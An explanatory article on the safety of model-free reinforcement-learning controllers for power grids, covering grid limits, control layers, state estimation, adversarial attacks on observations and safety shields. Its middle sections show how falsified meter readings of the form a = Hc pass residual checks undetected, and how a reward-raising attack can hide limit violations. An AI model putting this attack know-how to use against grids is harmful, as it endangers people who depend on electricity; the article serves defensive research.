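# Safety of model-free reinforcement learning in power and energy systems under attack

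## How power grids are controlled and what model-free reinforcement learning changes

Model-free reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, without building or using an explicit model of the system. Researchers have applied it to power grids, mostly in simulation, for tasks that range from holding the frequency steady to choosing which transmission lines to switch. Because the controller acts on measurements, an attacker who falsifies them can cause a controller that normally performs well to overload lines, push voltages out of their permitted range or black out customers. The amount of harm depends as much on the physics of the grid as on the controller.

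### What a grid must keep within limits

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers over lines that meet at substations. Storing electricity in bulk is expensive, so generators must produce most of it at the moment customers use it. The frequency of the alternating current, nominally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, rises when generation exceeds demand and drops when generation falls short. Large deviations change the generators' speed and can damage their turbine blades.

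Voltage has to be controlled more locally. It depends on reactive power, the energy that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in and around equipment, rather than the real power that runs a motor or a lamp. Reactive power travels only short distances under heavy load, so each region needs its own way to supply and absorb it. Voltage sags and can collapse uncontrollably when there is too little reactive power. Too much raises the voltage beyond what the insulation can withstand, causing dangerous arcs.

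Operators also keep the flow on each line below a thermal rating, because current heats the line and makes it stretch and sag. If it sags too close to a tree, a short circuit follows. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, a reprinted chapter of the official report on the 2003 North American blackout, explains that power divides among all connected paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, meaning their opposition to alternating current. Operators therefore cannot send power down a chosen line, and to reduce the flow on one line they mostly have to change the output of generators elsewhere.

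One overload can lead to another. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 70 megawatts apiece. If one trips (disconnects), its load shifts at once to the other two, which now carry 105 megawatts each. If one of those trips, the last line must carry 210. Real cascades run through hundreds of lines and generators. The cascade of 14 August 2003 affected an area with some 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), and parts of the United States had no power for two days.

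The standard defence is the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component, including the most important generator or line, without pushing the rest past their emergency ratings or stability limits. In the example above, operators would have to cap the total flow at 200 megawatts, although three healthy lines could carry 300. After a real loss, they must make the grid able to survive the next one, and the rules in force in 2003 gave them 30 minutes to do so. The criterion does not account for how likely each loss is.

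Voltage failures can also cascade, and they do so faster. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes this as Europe's first blackout from overvoltage. At 12:32:57, about 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces a second after that. Generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and tripped more of them. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened.

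### Layers of control, from relays to operators

Several layers of control run a power grid, each at a different speed. The fastest layer, protection relays, disconnects equipment without human approval when its current, voltage or frequency crosses a preset threshold. Slower layers restore the balance between supply and demand and arrange reserves. NERC, the North American standards body, describes this sequence for frequency in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). The table lists its time frames alongside those of protection and switching.

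| Layer | Typical time | What acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Fractions of a second to seconds | Relays that disconnect equipment or, at low frequency, blocks of customers |
| Inertia | 0 to 12 seconds | Energy stored in the rotating mass of generators |
| Primary frequency control | First seconds to about a minute | Governors, which adjust each generator to the frequency it measures locally |
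| Secondary frequency control | 1 to 10 minutes | Automatic generation control, run from the control room |
| Dispatch and reserves | 10 minutes to hours | Generation schedules and standby capacity |
| Switching | Minutes or longer | Operators who reconnect lines and reconfigure substations |

A governor works much like a car's cruise control. With a typical "droop" setting of 5 per cent, it would use a generator's full output to counter a frequency error of 3 hertz. Governors only stop the frequency from falling further, and automatic generation control then brings it back to its nominal value. Voltage control is divided in a similar way. Regulators on generators respond automatically, while operators connect capacitors, which supply reactive power, and reactors, which absorb it.

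Switching is the hardest layer of grid control to compute. An operator can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost by changing which lines, generators and loads share a connection inside a substation. In *RL2Grid*, a set of test tasks built with grid operators, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible actions for a substation with seven elements and more than 65,000 for some larger ones. No tractable method finds the best choice at scale, so operators switch by hand, guided by past practice. Viebahn (2022) describes work at the grid operator TenneT on decision-support tools that mimic the sequence of choices operators make.

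Researchers have tried reinforcement learning at almost every layer of grid control. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Making and Control in Power Systems* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2021) reviews its use for frequency, voltage and energy management, and *Machine Learning for Robust, Safe and Adaptive Cyber-Physical Energy System* (Kalathil) lists work on protection. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) stresses that the layer matters for safety. An operator has some time to refuse the actions of a switching policy that proposes one every five minutes, but no time to refuse those of a frequency controller that acts twenty times a second.

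### From the sensor to the controller

A governor reads its own sensor, but controllers responsible for more of the grid receive readings through more steps, and a reading can go wrong at any of them.

Instruments at a substation measure voltages, currents, power flows and the positions of switches. A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects these readings over communication links, typically polling each point every two to six seconds. The readings therefore arrive slightly out of step with one another, which NERC considers good enough for balancing. Software in the control room then performs state estimation. Given a vector of measurements $z$ and a function $h(x)$ for the readings that a grid in condition $x$ ought to produce, it commonly looks for the $x$ that minimises

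$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ expresses how noisy instrument $i$ is. A large leftover gap between a reading and its predicted value suggests a broken meter, and the software can discard it. Operators' displays and many control programs work from the resulting estimate.

The true condition of the grid is its *state*; the readings or estimates that reach the controller are its *observation*. In normal operation the two lie close together. An attacker can pull them apart, and a worked example from NERC shows what that would do even to a conventional controller. Automatic generation control steers by the area control error, the number of megawatts by which a region over- or under-produces:

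$$\text{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B(F_A - F_S).$$

Here $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled flows out of the region, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency, and $B$ is the region's obligation to support frequency. (NERC's full formula also corrects for meter error.) For example, a region has bought 300 megawatts but draws 310, with $B=-50$ megawatts per 0.1 hertz and a frequency of 60.01 hertz. The formula gives $-10+5=-5$, so the region should generate 5 megawatts more. If the inflow were misread as 290, the formula would give $+15$, and the controller, which uses no machine learning, would cut generation in a region that is already short of power.

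### Learning a policy from reward

Reinforcement learning treats control as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, the controller takes an action $a_t$, a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ follows, and the next state comes from a probability distribution $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that picks the action, nowadays usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

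$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The textbook policy acts on the state. A grid controller has only its observation.

In RL2Grid the system is a simulated transmission grid, the actions are switching operations or changes in generator output, and an episode is a month of operation in five-minute steps. Marchesini and colleagues define the reward as

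$$R=\alpha R_{\text{survive}}+\beta R_{\text{overload}}+\eta R_{\text{cost}}.$$

The survival term adds a fixed reward for every step the grid stays up. The overload term rises with the spare capacity on the lines and turns negative when they are overloaded, and the cost term penalizes energy losses and changes to the planned generation. The designer chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$, so the training target includes a judgement about how much money avoiding an overload is worth.

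What makes the learning "model-free" is easiest to see in Q-learning, a classic algorithm that Chen and colleagues set out. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

(Here $\alpha$ is a step size, unrelated to the weight above.) The algorithm doesn't use the distribution $P$, only the state that actually came next and the reward that came with it. Other model-free methods skip the table of values, or use it only as an aid, and directly adjust the policy network's weights to raise the estimated reward. These methods suit continuous actions, such as setting a battery's power output.

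Model-free reinforcement learning for power grids still depends on a model, because training nearly always takes place in a simulator. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that training on real equipment is rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings such as building energy management. The policy learns the grid's physics only through training samples. It contains no equation for a line flow that an engineer could check, and its weights absorb any error in the simulator.

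### The alternative: a model and limits on paper

Model predictive control is the natural comparison, because it also chooses actions step by step with an eye to the future. Its designer writes down how the grid responds, for instance as

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Ed_t,$$

where $x$ holds the angles and frequencies of the generators, $u$ the control actions and $d$ disturbances such as changes in load. The designer also writes down the limits on $x$ and $u$. At every step the controller predicts the consequences of possible action sequences, solves for the cheapest one that stays within the limits, carries out the first action only, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Zhang and Cortes (2019), in *Distributed bilayered control for transient frequency safety and system stability*, use a controller of this type to hold frequency close to a stated safe interval, with a faster controller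 on top to help guarantee it.

An engineer who distrusts a model-based controller can check its matrices, its limits and the range of disturbances it assumes. This is a real advantage, but only to the extent that the model is accurate. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that solar, wind and small distributed sources have made accurate models of large networks very difficult, and in some cases nearly impossible, to build. Chen and colleagues add that equipment connected through power electronics reduces the grid's inertia, so events unfold faster, while model predictive control has to solve an optimisation problem each time it acts. A trained neural network produces its answer almost immediately. The case for model-free learning rests on the difficulty of modelling the grid and of computing actions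 quickly enough, and it is strongest where both problems are severe.

### Why learned controllers need assurance of their own

Dobbe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to control in power systems*, gave an early account of the drawbacks of this trade-off. Drawing on classifications of failure from AI safety research, they focused on four safety problems and illustrated them with one case in frequency regulation and one in a distribution system, the lower-voltage network that supplies customers. A year later, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) still described safety requirements as less discussed than the promise of the methods. Several of the reasons for concern apply equally to controllers that don't use learning.

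Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which can give little weight to a rare blackout. The RL2Grid reward has no separate term for a blackout, so a policy loses only what it would have earned in the remaining steps. If the grid collapses with one hour left in a 30-day month, the policy loses 12 of its 8,640 survival rewards, or 0.14 per cent. A designer can add a large penalty for collapse, but it doesn't affect the average if no collapse occurs in the training episodes. Constrained training, which keeps the expected penalty for breaking limits below a threshold, only partly solves the problem. A policy can stay within a yearly allowance of voltage violations and still use all of it in one minute, whereas Su and colleagues point out that most grid limits must hold at every instant. Conventional dispatch often minimises expected cost too, but it must also satisfy the N-1 rule.

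Many designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the grid crosses a limit, which discourages violations but does not prevent them. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, tested this approach on a simulated grid with three generators, three loads and three controllable sources such as batteries. They trained a policy for 200 episodes of five simulated seconds each, with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which was 0.1 radian for the rotor angles. The policy broke the rotor-angle limit early in training and later kept to it, but broke it again in testing. A second policy, with a built-in filter that confined every action to a precomputed safe set, stayed within the limit under the same disturbances. This single example on a small, linearised grid does not show how often such failures happen, but it does show that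 keeping to a limit late in training does not guarantee keeping to it afterwards. Model predictive controllers also use penalties when engineers soften a limit so that the calculation always has a solution, but the softening is explicit in the formula.

The test failure is a small example of a wider problem, which is that a policy meets conditions absent from its training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) lists brittleness under rare disturbances and poor performance on unfamiliar grid layouts among the obstacles to deployment. More testing cannot settle the problem because there are too many combinations to test. The largest grid in RL2Grid has 186 lines, so there are 186 ways to lose one line, 17,205 ways to lose two and over a million ways to lose three, even before varying the weather, the load or the generators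 in service. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output, and concludes that critical infrastructure needs mathematical proof. He concedes that any such proof holds only while the real grid stays consistent with the mathematical model. Conventional defences also fail when events differ from those they were designed for. In Spain and Portugal, automatic load shedding activated as designed, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a blackout driven by overvoltage.

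It is also impossible to read a trained policy's reasoning from its weights. In Tabas and Zhang's experiment, the conventional controller was a linear rule with 18 coefficients, each of which sets how strongly one device responds to one generator's angle or frequency. A network of the size they trained for the same job has about 68,000 weights, none of which means anything alone. Xie, in *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of AI safety from the grid operator's side, notes that this makes the failure modes of such models hard to audit or prevent. But a readable rule helps only if someone acts on what it shows. Many renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to real power, which plainly implied that they would not respond to a rising voltage, and ENTSO-E counts this among the causes of the blackout. Some of the knowledge used in conventional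 grid control is also unwritten, such as an experienced operator's feel for switching.

Most software relies on someone being able to notice a mistake and undo it. On a power grid, speed and physical damage remove that remedy for every kind of controller. When the Iberian cascade began, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators, who switched the reactors by hand, could not connect the rest in time. In the 24 seconds before the region separated from its neighbours, a SCADA system with the usual polling interval would have refreshed each reading between four and twelve times. A learned controller could in principle have acted in that time, which is a good argument for having one, but it could also have acted wrongly with nobody able to intervene.

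### Where an attacker can act

All of this concerns honest mistakes. An attacker can look for the rare condition on purpose, and so the average over ordinary days becomes a still poorer guide. Xie lists data, models, communication channels and control interfaces as exposed. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the points of attack come down to four:

- **Measurements:** an observation attack changes what the controller reads and leaves the grid untouched; false data injection falsifies the measurements, often so that the operator's consistency checks do not notice.
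- **Commands:** the policy chooses a sound action, and the attacker alters, delays or blocks it on the way to the equipment.
- **Training data or reward:** the attacker corrupts the experience from which the policy learns, so that the policy itself comes out wrong.
- **The physical grid:** a physical disturbance attack disconnects a line or switches many loads at once, and the controller reads accurate measurements of a grid in trouble.

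Conventional control also has three of these exposures. Corrupted training has no close counterpart in a governor, because an engineer enters the droop setting by hand and can read it back.

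## What theory says about a controller that reads false measurements

Control rooms use state estimation to compare each meter reading with all the others, which exposes a broken meter. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows the grid well enough can falsify readings without this comparison detecting them.

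### False readings that agree with one another

Their result concerns the linear approximation of power flow that engineers call the DC model, in which the readings are

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $x$ is the vector of unknown voltage angles, $e$ is ordinary meter error, and the matrix $H$ depends on the grid's layout and line impedances. The software finds the best-fitting estimate $\hat{x}$ and raises an alarm when the residual $\lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert$ exceeds a threshold.

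Now let an attacker add $a = Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$. This is exactly the change that the meters would show if the true angles had shifted by $c$. The estimate is a linear function of the readings, so it moves to $\hat{x}+c$, and the residual becomes

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

It has not changed at all, however large $c$ is. If the honest readings passed the check, the false ones pass too.

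This example has one unknown, $x$, and three meters. Two parallel lines join two substations, and the second has half the impedance of the first, so it carries twice the power. Meters 1 and 2 read the two flows at the sending end. Meter 3 reads the first line from the far end, where the sign is reversed. This gives $H = (1, 2, -1)$, and if the meters are trusted equally, the best fit is $\hat{x} = (z_1 + 2z_2 - z_3)/6$. Suppose the true value is $x = 50$ and the meters are perfect.

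| Case | Readings (megawatts) | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 50, 100, −50 | 50 | 0 |
| Meter 2 falsified alone | 50, 80, −50 | 43.3 | 11.5 |
| All three falsified in proportion ($c=-10$) | 40, 80, −40 | 40 | 0 |

Both attacks make meter 2 show 80 megawatts on a line that actually carries 100. The other two meters' readings are inconsistent with this false reading in the first attack but consistent with it in the second. In the second case, if the line is rated at 100 megawatts, a controller acting on the estimate could add 20 megawatts to a line that is already at its limit.

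### What the attacker needs and what defenders can do

The attacker must know $H$ and be able to alter enough meters. In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that with $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns, any $m-n+1$ meters are enough. In the toy case that means all three. On a large grid, an attacker who chooses the meters well can need far fewer. In simulations on a standard 300-bus test system (a bus is a connection point in the network), the attacker had to alter 10 of the 1,122 meters in most cases to shift one chosen unknown by a chosen amount.

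They acknowledge several obstacles. The layout of a grid changes with daily maintenance and unplanned outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters sit inside protected substations. The DC model becomes inaccurate on large systems. Finally, experienced operators might notice that something is off. This safeguard disappears if a learned controller acts on the estimate directly.

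Later work shows that undetectable attacks are also possible under the full nonlinear equations, not only under the DC model. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives their form as $a = h(\hat{x}+c) - h(\hat{x})$, so the attacker needs the current state estimate as well as the model. *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks on Power System* (2025) adds that the false flows must still balance at every bus inside the attacked area, which limits where the area's boundary can lie. These requirements make the attack harder to prepare, but an attack that meets them still passes the consistency check.

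The most direct defence is to protect some meters. If the protected meters alone determine $x$, every nonzero $c$ would have to change at least one of their readings, so no undetectable attack remains. In the toy case, protecting any single meter is enough. A real grid has hundreds of unknowns, and the cost rises accordingly. Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids*, review the alternatives and find a weakness in each. Phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings, give an independent view of the grid but depend on GPS signals that an attacker can spoof. Detectors based on machine learning catch some attacks that the residual misses, but adversarial inputs can fool them.

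Their main subject is moving target defence, in which the operator alters the impedance of some lines to make the attacker's copy of $H$ out of date. In the toy case, if the operator changes the second entry of $H$ from 2 to 2.2 and the attacker still uses the old matrix, the third attack in the table leaves a residual of about 1.1 megawatts instead of zero. That is detectable in principle, but ordinary meter noise could easily hide it. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note more generally that a defence can rule out perfectly undetectable attacks without reliably detecting the remaining ones. Moving target defence also raises generating costs and losses, because it moves the grid away from its cheapest settings. Sun, Esnaola and Poor (2024), in *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid*, found that an attacker who knows which lines the operator is altering, but not their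 new values, can sometimes stay hidden. They also give a condition on the grid's layout that is sufficient to prevent this.

Monitoring the readings over time also does not detect every attack. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) constructed false observations with exactly the same statistics as true ones, and this disguise made the attack only slightly less damaging. In the paper's one-step example, an unrestricted attack cut the controller's expected reward from 1 to 0, and the perfectly disguised attack cut it to 1/6.

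### A decision problem with an adversary in the middle

Getting false data past a check is only the first half of an attack. The harm depends on what the policy does with them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this question its standard form. They take the ordinary Markov decision process and add an adversary $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, before the policy reads it. A set $B(s)$ limits the choice, typically to observations within some distance $\epsilon$ of the truth. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value under the worst such adversary satisfies

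$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right].$$

Only the policy takes the false state $\hat{s}$ as input. The physics and the reward still depend on the true state $s$. A physical disturbance attack would instead change the transition probabilities $P$, and it requires a different theory.

For a fixed policy, applying the equation repeatedly converges to the worst-case value. Finding the best policy is harder. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues show that the best ordinary policy receives no reward once the adversary mixes up its observations, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still receives some. They also prove that an optimal policy may not exist, because the policy that does best from one starting state can do worse than another policy from a different starting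 state.

These results assume that the policy uses only the latest observation. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang and Chen (2021) found that a network with a memory of past states and actions can be more robust. Memory should also help on a grid, where many quantities cannot change arbitrarily between readings.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss. They show that the drop in value is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})$. This distance runs from 0, when the false reading does not affect the choice of action, to 1, when it changes the choice completely. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in the constant and corrected it to

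$$\frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The correction is small. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between $-1$ and $1$, it raises the constant from 182 to 200. The square in the denominator matters much more. Two policies with such rewards can differ in value by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only while the distance is below $1-\gamma$, which is 0.1 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.01 for $\gamma=0.99$.

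### Training against the adversary

The natural response is to train the policy while the adversary is at work. Written out in full, adversarial training is a max-min problem,

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi\circ\nu),$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ is the policy acting on falsified observations. Nobody solves this exactly for a neural network of useful size, so what researchers call adversarial training is always some approximation to it.

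The simplest approximation feeds attacked observations into ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their test environments this made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. They preferred to penalize the policy whenever a small change in the observation changes its action. Andam and colleagues point out that this penalty usually needs less data because it requires no extra runs under attack. Zhang and Chen instead trained the policy together with a learned adversary.

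In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) posed the same max-min problem for an attacker who disconnects transmission lines. They trained the controller against a single fixed attacker, citing evidence that alternately training the controller and the attacker converges slowly, and left the full problem for later work. A policy trained this way has no mathematical guarantee that it can handle a different attacker.

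### Why the best constrained policy has no margin

So far the attacker has only been trying to lower the reward. Grid operators care more about limits, which constrained training handles separately by keeping the expected total cost of violations, $V_c$, within a threshold $\kappa$. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved roughly that a policy trained this way is easier to push over its limits, though one might expect it to be harder.

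A policy is called *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the threshold. A tempting policy must therefore exceed the threshold. In grid control, a policy that lets lines run above their ratings may be tempting because it avoids the expense of moving generation elsewhere.

When tempting policies exist, the optimal permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the threshold, $V_c = \kappa$. Suppose the threshold is 4, the proposed optimum has reward 100 and cost 2, and a tempting policy has reward 120 and cost 12. A controller could choose between them at random each day, running the tempting policy with probability 0.2. Its expected cost would be $0.2\times 12 + 0.8\times 2 = 4$, which the threshold allows, and its expected reward would be 104, so the proposed policy was not optimal. The same argument rules out any policy whose expected cost is below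 the threshold.

Strictly, the argument requires policies that can randomize in this way, although Liu, Guo and colleagues note that the conclusion holds without randomization in most environments. It also concerns averages, so the cost on a single day can fall on either side of the threshold. Because an optimally trained policy has no margin, any false reading that raises its expected cost even slightly makes it violate the constraint.

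This leads to their most surprising result, which concerns an attacker who tries to *increase* the reward. If false observations make an optimal constrained policy earn more than it did before, it is behaving like a tempting policy, and every tempting policy breaks the threshold. Engineers commonly set an alarm for poor performance, but few would set one for unusually good performance. On a grid, the operator would see lower costs that day. Accurate line flow measurements would reveal the overloads, but an attacker able to carry out the false data injection described above could falsify those too.

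Liu, Guo and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots. In one task, a car earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving its track. Shifting its observations by at most 0.05 raised the average cost per run from 0.16 to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625. A higher reward helps hide the attack, but the reward rose in only four of the six tasks. It fell in the other two, in one of them from 707 to 122, a drop any monitor would catch. The theorem applies only if the policy is optimal and the attack succeeds in raising the reward, and neither is certain in practice.

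Adversarial training helped a great deal in these tests but lowered reward. Training the car's policy against a cost-raising attacker brought its cost under attack down to 0.02 or less, while its reward without an attack fell by 10 per cent. The largest fall in reward, 56 per cent, was for a drone flying in a circle. In theory, a policy that stays within the threshold against the strongest possible cost-raising attacker stays within it against every attacker with the same bound. Staying within the threshold against the attacker used in training does not guarantee this, because that attacker is not the strongest possible one. It follows the gradient of a learned cost estimate, which may be wrong and which predicts the policy's future cost without an attack.

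*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this gap by exposing policies trained against that attacker to falsification that builds up over successive steps. The average cost rose from 8.6 to 25.3 in one robot task and from 4.6 to 29.3 in another, but barely changed in the other two. The paper's own training method reduced the two high costs to 3.8 and 1.6. Against the older attacker, however, its cost in the first task was 15.6, compared with 8.6 for the older method.

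### How much a small error can cost

Experiments like these cannot rule out a worse attacker. A mathematical bound can, and Liu, Guo and colleagues derive one for the total cost of violations. It requires the policy to be smooth, in the sense that moving the observation by a distance $d$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Ld$ in total variation. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest falsification, $C_m$ the largest cost in a single step, and $p$ the highest probability, from any state, of entering an unsafe state in one step. Write $T$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$. Then a policy that respects the threshold without an attack satisfies, under attack,

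$$V_c-\kappa \le 2L\epsilon C_m\, T\,(1+4\gamma L\epsilon T)\,(p+\gamma T).$$

If the attacker can change nothing, or if the policy ignores its observations, the right-hand side vanishes, as it should. What happens in between depends mostly on the discount factor. Take $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$, $C_m=1$ and $p=0.1$. At a discount of 0.9 the added cost is at most

$$0.02\times 10\times 1.36\times 9.1\approx 2.5.$$

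The total cost cannot exceed $C_mT=10$ in any case, so this is a real guarantee. At a discount of 0.99 the same formula gives

$$0.02\times 100\times 4.96\times 99.1\approx 983,$$

and the total cannot exceed 100. The guarantee has become empty. To bring the added cost below 100 again, the falsification would have to shrink to about 0.0025.

A tighter proof would not give a useful bound over long horizons without further assumptions. The same work shows that falsifying one observation adds at most $2L\epsilon C_m(p+\gamma T)$, which is about 2 out of 100 in the second example. Summing this over all later steps, with discounting, gives 198, which is lower than 983 but still uninformative because it exceeds 100. The bound is this loose because the proof allows a worst case in which one wrong action can keep the system at maximum cost forever. Governors, protection relays and operators often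 bring real grids back from a mistake, but the formula does not account for them.

An empty bound therefore means only that this argument cannot rule out small errors causing large harm. The one-step figure is more encouraging because it limits the effect of a short attack. In the same example, ten falsified steps could add at most about 20 out of 100. That is a good reason to value quick detection, even when the detector cannot stop the first few false readings.

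The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in real time depends on how often the controller acts. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, which is five seconds for a frequency controller acting twenty times a second and more than eight hours for a switching policy acting every five minutes. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applies the decision problem of Zhang and colleagues to a distribution network, with a discount factor of 0.995 and voltage measurements falsified by up to 10% of the nominal voltage. Both values are well outside the range in which the bound is useful.

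Their controller also fails the smoothness condition. It always takes the highest-scoring action from its network, so its choice can change completely between two nearly identical observations, and no finite $L$ satisfies the condition. Any grid controller that deterministically picks one action from a list, such as which line to switch, has the same problem. The bound suits policies that spread probability over many actions and shift it gradually as the observation changes.

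Even where it applies, the bound shares the weakness of constrained training itself, since it limits an expected total and leaves single instants open.

The size of the error, $\epsilon$, is also an assumption that needs justification. The operator's consistency check cannot justify it, because the attack $a=Hc$ passes for any $c$. Protected meters can limit $c$, and so can independent knowledge of which grid states are physically possible. A safety shield that allows for measurement error also needs $\epsilon$ before it can guarantee anything.

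## What a safety shield guarantees and what it assumes

A safety shield is a separate module that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that would break a limit. A safety proof then only has to cover the shield, which is simpler than a neural network with tens of thousands of weights. *SAVER* (2021), a design for a learned voltage regulator, identifies the lack of formal safety guarantees as a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real grids, and shields are the most common solution. A shield's guarantees hold only if it has an accurate model of the grid, a true reading of the grid's state, at least one safe action to choose and enough time to find it.

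A small example shows how each of these can fail. A solar plant sits at the end of a feeder, a line that carries power between a substation and customers. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, describe feeders with a linear approximation in which voltage rises with real power $p$ and reactive power $q$, and they cite the standard requirement that voltage stay within 5 per cent of its rated value. With illustrative numbers for a single plant,

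$$v = 1 + 0.04p + 0.05q,\qquad v\le 1.05,\qquad -0.5\le q\le 0.5.$$

The weather determines $p$ and the policy chooses $q$, which is negative when the plant absorbs reactive power. The upper voltage limit can be rearranged as $q \le 1-0.8p$. At $p=1.5$, a policy that proposes $q=0$ would raise the voltage to 1.06, so the shield must reduce $q$ to $-0.2$ or lower. The voltage never reaches the lower limit of 0.95, because $v$ cannot fall below 0.975.

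### Checking one step ahead

The most direct design simulates the proposed action and blocks it if the result breaks a limit. Malik built such a shield for Grid2Op, an open simulator of transmission-grid operation. Before each action takes effect, the shield simulates the grid one step forward and computes the load on every line. If any line would exceed its rating, the shield searches a small precomputed list of actions that tend to relieve overloads and picks the safe one that differs from the proposal in the fewest controls. The list has to be short because the controller acts every five minutes, and testing all 65,000 actions of a large substation would take nearly 11 minutes at a hundredth of a second per simulation.

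Malik describes safety under this shield as a runtime invariant that doesn't depend on the quality of the policy, and the check does work the same way whatever network proposes the action. But in Malik's equations the next state depends on outside disturbances, such as a lost line, which the shield's simulation leaves out. An approved action is therefore safe only if nothing unexpected happens in the next step. There is also no proof that the short list always contains a safe action. In normal operation, the shielded runs averaged 187.6 of a possible 200 steps, so some ended early.

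Where actions are continuous, a shield can instead move the proposed action just far enough to make it safe. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, first train a model on records of random actions to predict a safety quantity $c$, such as a temperature, one step ahead:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

A neural network computes the sensitivity $g$ from the current state. The shield then finds the action closest to the proposal $a_0$ that keeps the prediction at or below the limit $C$. If at most one limit is binding, the answer is a formula:

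$$a^* = a_0-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g^\top a_0-C}{g^\top g}\right).$$

In the feeder, $c(s)$ is $1+0.04p$ and $g$ is 0.05. When $p=1.5$ and the proposed action is $q=0$, $\lambda$ is $0.01/0.0025=4$ and the corrected action is $-4\times0.05=-0.2$, as before. This takes a few arithmetic operations, so it is fast enough even for a frequency controller.

The formula keeps the *predicted* voltage within the limit. If the learned sensitivity were 0.06 instead of the true 0.05, the shield would choose $q=-0.167$ and the real voltage would be 1.0517, above the limit. The formula also ignores the plant's range, so at $p=2.1$ it returns $q=-0.68$, which the plant cannot deliver. Dalal and colleagues explicitly assume that a safe action exists. They also assume that only one limit binds at a time, and defend this with the example of a robot, which has only one nearest obstacle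 at a time. This argument is less convincing for a feeder, where several neighbouring voltages can reach their limits in the same sunny hour.

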